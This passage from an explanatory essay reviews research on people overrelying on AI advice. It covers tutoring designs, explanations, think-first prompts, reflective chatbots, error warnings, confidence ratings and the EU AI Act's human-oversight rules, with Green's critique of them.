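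Chatbots can also help while leaving people some of the work. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 lowered high school students' later unaided results, while a version designed as a tutor did less harm. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a system that guides students to ask for specific help with a problem. Students who used it gained an average of 1.9 points on a test of what they remembered, while those who had ordinary help gained 0.3. One participant said that with ChatGPT they would have pasted in the whole problem and copied back the response.

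Withholding help can also hurt learning, because a student who is completely stuck may learn nothing and give up. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) explains that educational researchers call this tradeoff the assistance dilemma. It has no fixed solution, because the same hint can be too much for one student and too little for another. Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how many they can request. The chess trial didn't test either rule, since it compared unlimited access to the best move with no access.

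How much skill someone needs also depends on what they will have to do without the machine. A club player who only wants to know the best move in a newspaper puzzle loses nothing by asking an engine. A radiologist who always works with an AI still needs the skill to read scans alone, because the AI will miss some cancers and finding them takes that same skill.

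## Ways to make people check advice

Designers and lawmakers have tried to reduce overreliance by explaining an AI's advice, making people think before they see it, warning them about errors, showing how confident the system is, and requiring human oversight by law. Each of these could reduce how often people follow wrong advice just by making them more reluctant to follow any advice, which may not meet the override threshold. A remedy works only if it makes final decisions more accurate, so a trial has to measure how often people follow right advice as well as wrong advice.

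### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations were meant to help people notice when an AI's reasons were bad. They usually highlight the details that counted most towards the answer, such as the words that led a program to classify a hotel review as fake. Most trials found that such explanations didn't help people tell right advice from wrong, and in some they made people trust the AI more even when it was wrong. Other trials reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those trials was much better than its users, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have helped.

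Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed this. In 24 it didn't. In 21 of those, people and AI together failed to beat the better of the two, and in the other three they did just as well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five cases where the explanation did allow verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The split may look cleaner than it is, since Fok and Weld sorted experiments whose results were already known, and they accept that verification is a matter of degree.

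Solving a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can check a drawn route by tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 340 people which of four exits a maze led to. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and half of the participants also saw its route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

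On small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. When the researchers gave the route in words instead ("left, up, right"), people overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation, because following the words across the maze was nearly as tiring as solving it. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong answer, but a real system that could detect when its route crossed a wall could also avoid giving that route.

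Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. Suppose solving a large maze takes two minutes and tracing the AI's route takes 20 seconds. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, people find one error for every ten minutes of solving or 100 seconds of tracing. If it is wrong on one in fifty, finding an error takes 100 minutes of solving or about 17 minutes of tracing. As an adviser improves, people gain less from checking its advice, so they will keep checking only if checking also becomes easier.

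The researchers compare the highlighted route to the continuation a chess engine shows with its recommended move. A club player can check a continuation that wins a piece by playing through it and looking for better replies. If the continuation instead ends in a quiet position that the engine scores at +0.60, the player still has to trust the engine's evaluation. Many medical and legal decisions resemble the quiet position, because no explanation can establish at the time of the decision whether, for example, a defendant will reoffend.

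### Explanations that make the AI seem competent

An explanation can also raise people's opinion of the AI, which may cancel out the explanation's benefits. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the verdict. The researchers altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time. Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

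The researchers then estimated a chain of effects on harmful switches, in which someone gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Each coefficient is the change, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the previous factor in the chain.

1. Explanations made the AI's reasoning seem clearer (0.19).
2. With trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches (−0.26).
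3. People who found it clearer also thought the AI more competent (0.80), and those who thought it competent made more harmful switches (0.27). Multiplied together, these links add 0.21.
4. People who found it clearer also held the AI more responsible (0.66), and those who did so made more harmful switches (0.33), which adds another 0.22.
5. The sum is about 0.17, so people who found the AI clearer made more harmful switches overall.

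Only the first link is based on random assignment. People may have rated the AI as competent because they had already followed it, and the ratings overlapped so much that the protective effect in step 2 could be a statistical artifact. The explanations probably did little either way. Multiplying the first link by the total gives about 0.03, and the simple correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches (0.11) could be due to chance.

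Matschak and colleagues stress that trust and responsibility predicted harmful switches but not helpful ones. But in total, finding the AI clear went with more switches of both kinds (0.17 each), which suggests that people followed it more without becoming better at choosing when. This couldn't improve their answers because the AI was right only half of the time, though the same increase in reliance might have helped with an AI that was usually right.

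Explanations also didn't improve accuracy in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants got 49.8% right after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, though they became more confident. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would have done better by copying it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't change people's confidence. It averaged about 5.8 on a seven-point scale when the AI was right and 5.7 when it was wrong, so people had little sense of which advice to doubt.

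Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that designers should focus on getting people to check the system's advice.

### Making people think first

One way to make people check advice is to withhold it at first. In the best-known test of this, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The researchers call these three measures cognitive forcing functions, and found no clear differences between them.

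| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first cut overreliance by a quarter but barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% if they had to think first. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss offset most of the gain from reduced overreliance. Someone who always copied the AI's choice of ingredient would have scored 75%.

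The result would probably be better if the adviser were closer to the person's own level, or if wrong advice did much more harm than a missed improvement. People who commit to an answer first also tend to discount advice that contradicts it, which may not happen with a delay. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first did no better overall than doctors who saw a strong AI's answer first.

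Whether people see advice before or after forming their own judgement matters more when the advice is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in a simulated court, and incorrect AI support did more harm if they saw it before forming a judgement. Designs for other kinds of work have had weaker effects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of making people think about an AI's plan for a writing task and found few reliable differences in how often they missed its errors or doubted sound work.

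### Prompts to reflect

A chatbot can also ask questions instead of giving an answer. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, compared the two approaches in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a trial with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. One group had no chatbot, and another could choose whether to use one. The other two groups had to send a chatbot at least one message before answering. For one of these groups, the chatbot gave ordinary advice. For the other, it prompted people to think about the problem and gave no direct answer.

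Each question tested a well-known bias using two versions of a problem that should lead to the same answer. In one, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. They should have switched whether they had paid $300 or $30, since the money was gone, but many who had paid more stayed with the hotel. In another, a taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes to the airport, and the passenger either caught the flight or missed it. A third asked how many babies are born in the US each day, after mentioning a random number, either 100 or 50,000.

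| Difference between the two versions | No chatbot | Chatbot that advised |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the hotel (paid $300 or $30) | 29 points | 16 points |
| Chose the less reliable route (flight missed or caught) | 32 points | 10 points |
| Median estimate of daily births (50,000 or 100 mentioned) | 24,000 | 2,000 |

Ordinary advice reduced all three biases. The reflective chatbot didn't significantly reduce the first and was less effective than ordinary advice against the second. It led some people to judge two versions of a moral dilemma more similarly, but more consistent judgments aren't necessarily more accurate. For people who only need the right answer, a chatbot that can give it is more useful than one that asks them to reflect.

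The chatbot's advice wasn't always good. One question offered a magazine subscription with or without a decoy, an option that nobody should want because another gives more for the same price. The decoy swayed people who received advice but had no effect on people without a chatbot. The chatbot correctly described the trick and then recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote.

Dropout makes the comparisons with the control group uncertain. The survey was finished by 94% of those who started it without a chatbot, 70% with the advising chatbot and 65% with the reflective one, and those who stayed may have been more patient to begin with. Comparing the two chatbots is safer because their dropout rates were similar. Both chatbots also added nearly four minutes to a survey that otherwise took six. Neither had a lasting effect, since all groups did about equally well on two similar problems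 without AI at the end.

### Warnings about errors

A warning takes almost no effort to give, and people may need one even after they stop using the AI. Helena Matute's laboratory at the University of Deusto in Spain had found that people who worked with a biased AI kept repeating its mistakes when they later worked without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings prevent this.

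Participants classified pictures of tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and always got one type wrong, such as the ten with 40% dark cells. Participants then classified 25 more on their own. In the first experiment, the warning was that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the others, it was a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

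| Errors on the type of sample the AI got wrong | AI on, no warning | AI on, warning | AI off, no warning | AI off, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| Second experiment | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| Third experiment | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

Errors on the other samples hardly changed, so the warnings did not make people reject good advice. Wording may matter too. In the first experiment, people who read that the AI was 80% correct had an error rate of 20% while it was on, though the difference between them and people who read that it was 20% wrong could be due to chance.

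In the third experiment, the warning did not stop people from following the AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute think it still protected them afterwards, because once the AI was off, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had its help. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for this protection is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

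The remedy also had limits. People without the AI made errors on about 3% of the first 60 samples, while both groups with it made errors on about 6%, so removing the AI would have been the most effective measure. More than 80% of those who had the AI in this experiment said they had noticed mistakes, and they put its error rate at about 20%, slightly above the true 17%, so they did not follow it out of a belief that it was infallible.

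### Stated confidence

Unlike a general warning, a confidence rating on each answer could show people which advice to doubt. A chess tool's attention signal marks a position as important but doesn't show how far to trust the machine there, as a confidence rating would.

Suppose an AI answers 80% of questions correctly and a person answers 75% correctly. The AI is confident on half of the questions and gets 95% of those right, but it is unsure on the rest and gets only 65% right. If the person still gets 75% right where the AI is unsure, they can follow the AI only when it is confident and get 85% right overall, more than either would alone.

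This can fail for two reasons. First, the AI may be unsure because the questions are hard for everyone. If the person is right only 60% of the time on those questions, the same strategy gives 77.5%, which is worse than always following the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which this happened, as users also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. Second, the AI's confidence may be unrelated to whether it is right. It would then be right 80% of the time on both halves, and a person who overrode it on one of them would again get 77.5%.

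People must also respond to the rating, and their reactions are hard to predict. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a question-answering experiment in which the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of whether people switched to its answer, but the quality of its explanation made a considerable difference. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a case in which people relied too little on AI judgments made with high confidence.

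Chatbots usually express doubt in words, and according to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), small changes in phrasing can change how people react. Research summarised in *Referential Uncertainty* found that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept the answers, but no more accurate. It lowered reliance on both right and wrong answers. The paper also cites evidence that people decide whether to accept advice based more on the accuracy they have observed than on the AI's stated confidence, which fits the effect of feedback in the chatbot experiments.

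In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), planners who saw the uncertainty in a forecast felt less sure of their decisions than those who saw only the forecast. Confidence had no significant relation to how well they did the task, so being less sure can't be taken as an improvement here, though it is sometimes treated as a sign that people are being more careful.

### The duty to oversee

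The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's human oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. They must also enable overseers to disregard or override the output, and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls "automation bias".

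These rules don't apply yet. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for delaying the rules without solving the Act's problems.

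The experiments give little reason to think that awareness is enough. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and that the instruments beside it could not, and many still followed its advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of automation bias in design and context. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how much time a clerk has for each case and whether overriding the system leads to trouble with a supervisor.

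Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Governments often justify using a risky algorithm by promising that a person will check its output. People are mostly unable to do this well, so the promise makes a faulty system look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the overseer instead of those who built or bought the system. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

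Defenders of Article 14 can reply that the Act also sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and data quality of high-risk systems. Oversight also has purposes besides catching individual errors. Somebody has to be able to stop a system that breaks down, and a person refused a benefit may want to put their case to a human being. Overseers can therefore be useful, but Green's point still applies when a regulator accepts a system only because someone is supposed to correct its mistakes.

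A stronger reply to Green is to test whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist could confirm that a warning and an override button exist, but Green objects to that kind of reassurance. An experiment could compare the system's decisions with and without the overseer.

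Counting overrides would not be enough to show whether overseers reduce errors. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and an overseer corrects six of them but also changes ten correct decisions to wrong ones. The record would show 16 interventions, which looks like active supervision, but errors would rise from 20 to 24. A realistic test would also need thousands of cases to measure such a small difference. Testers could save time by planting extra errors, but overseers who see more mistakes than usual may become more alert than they would be in ordinary work.
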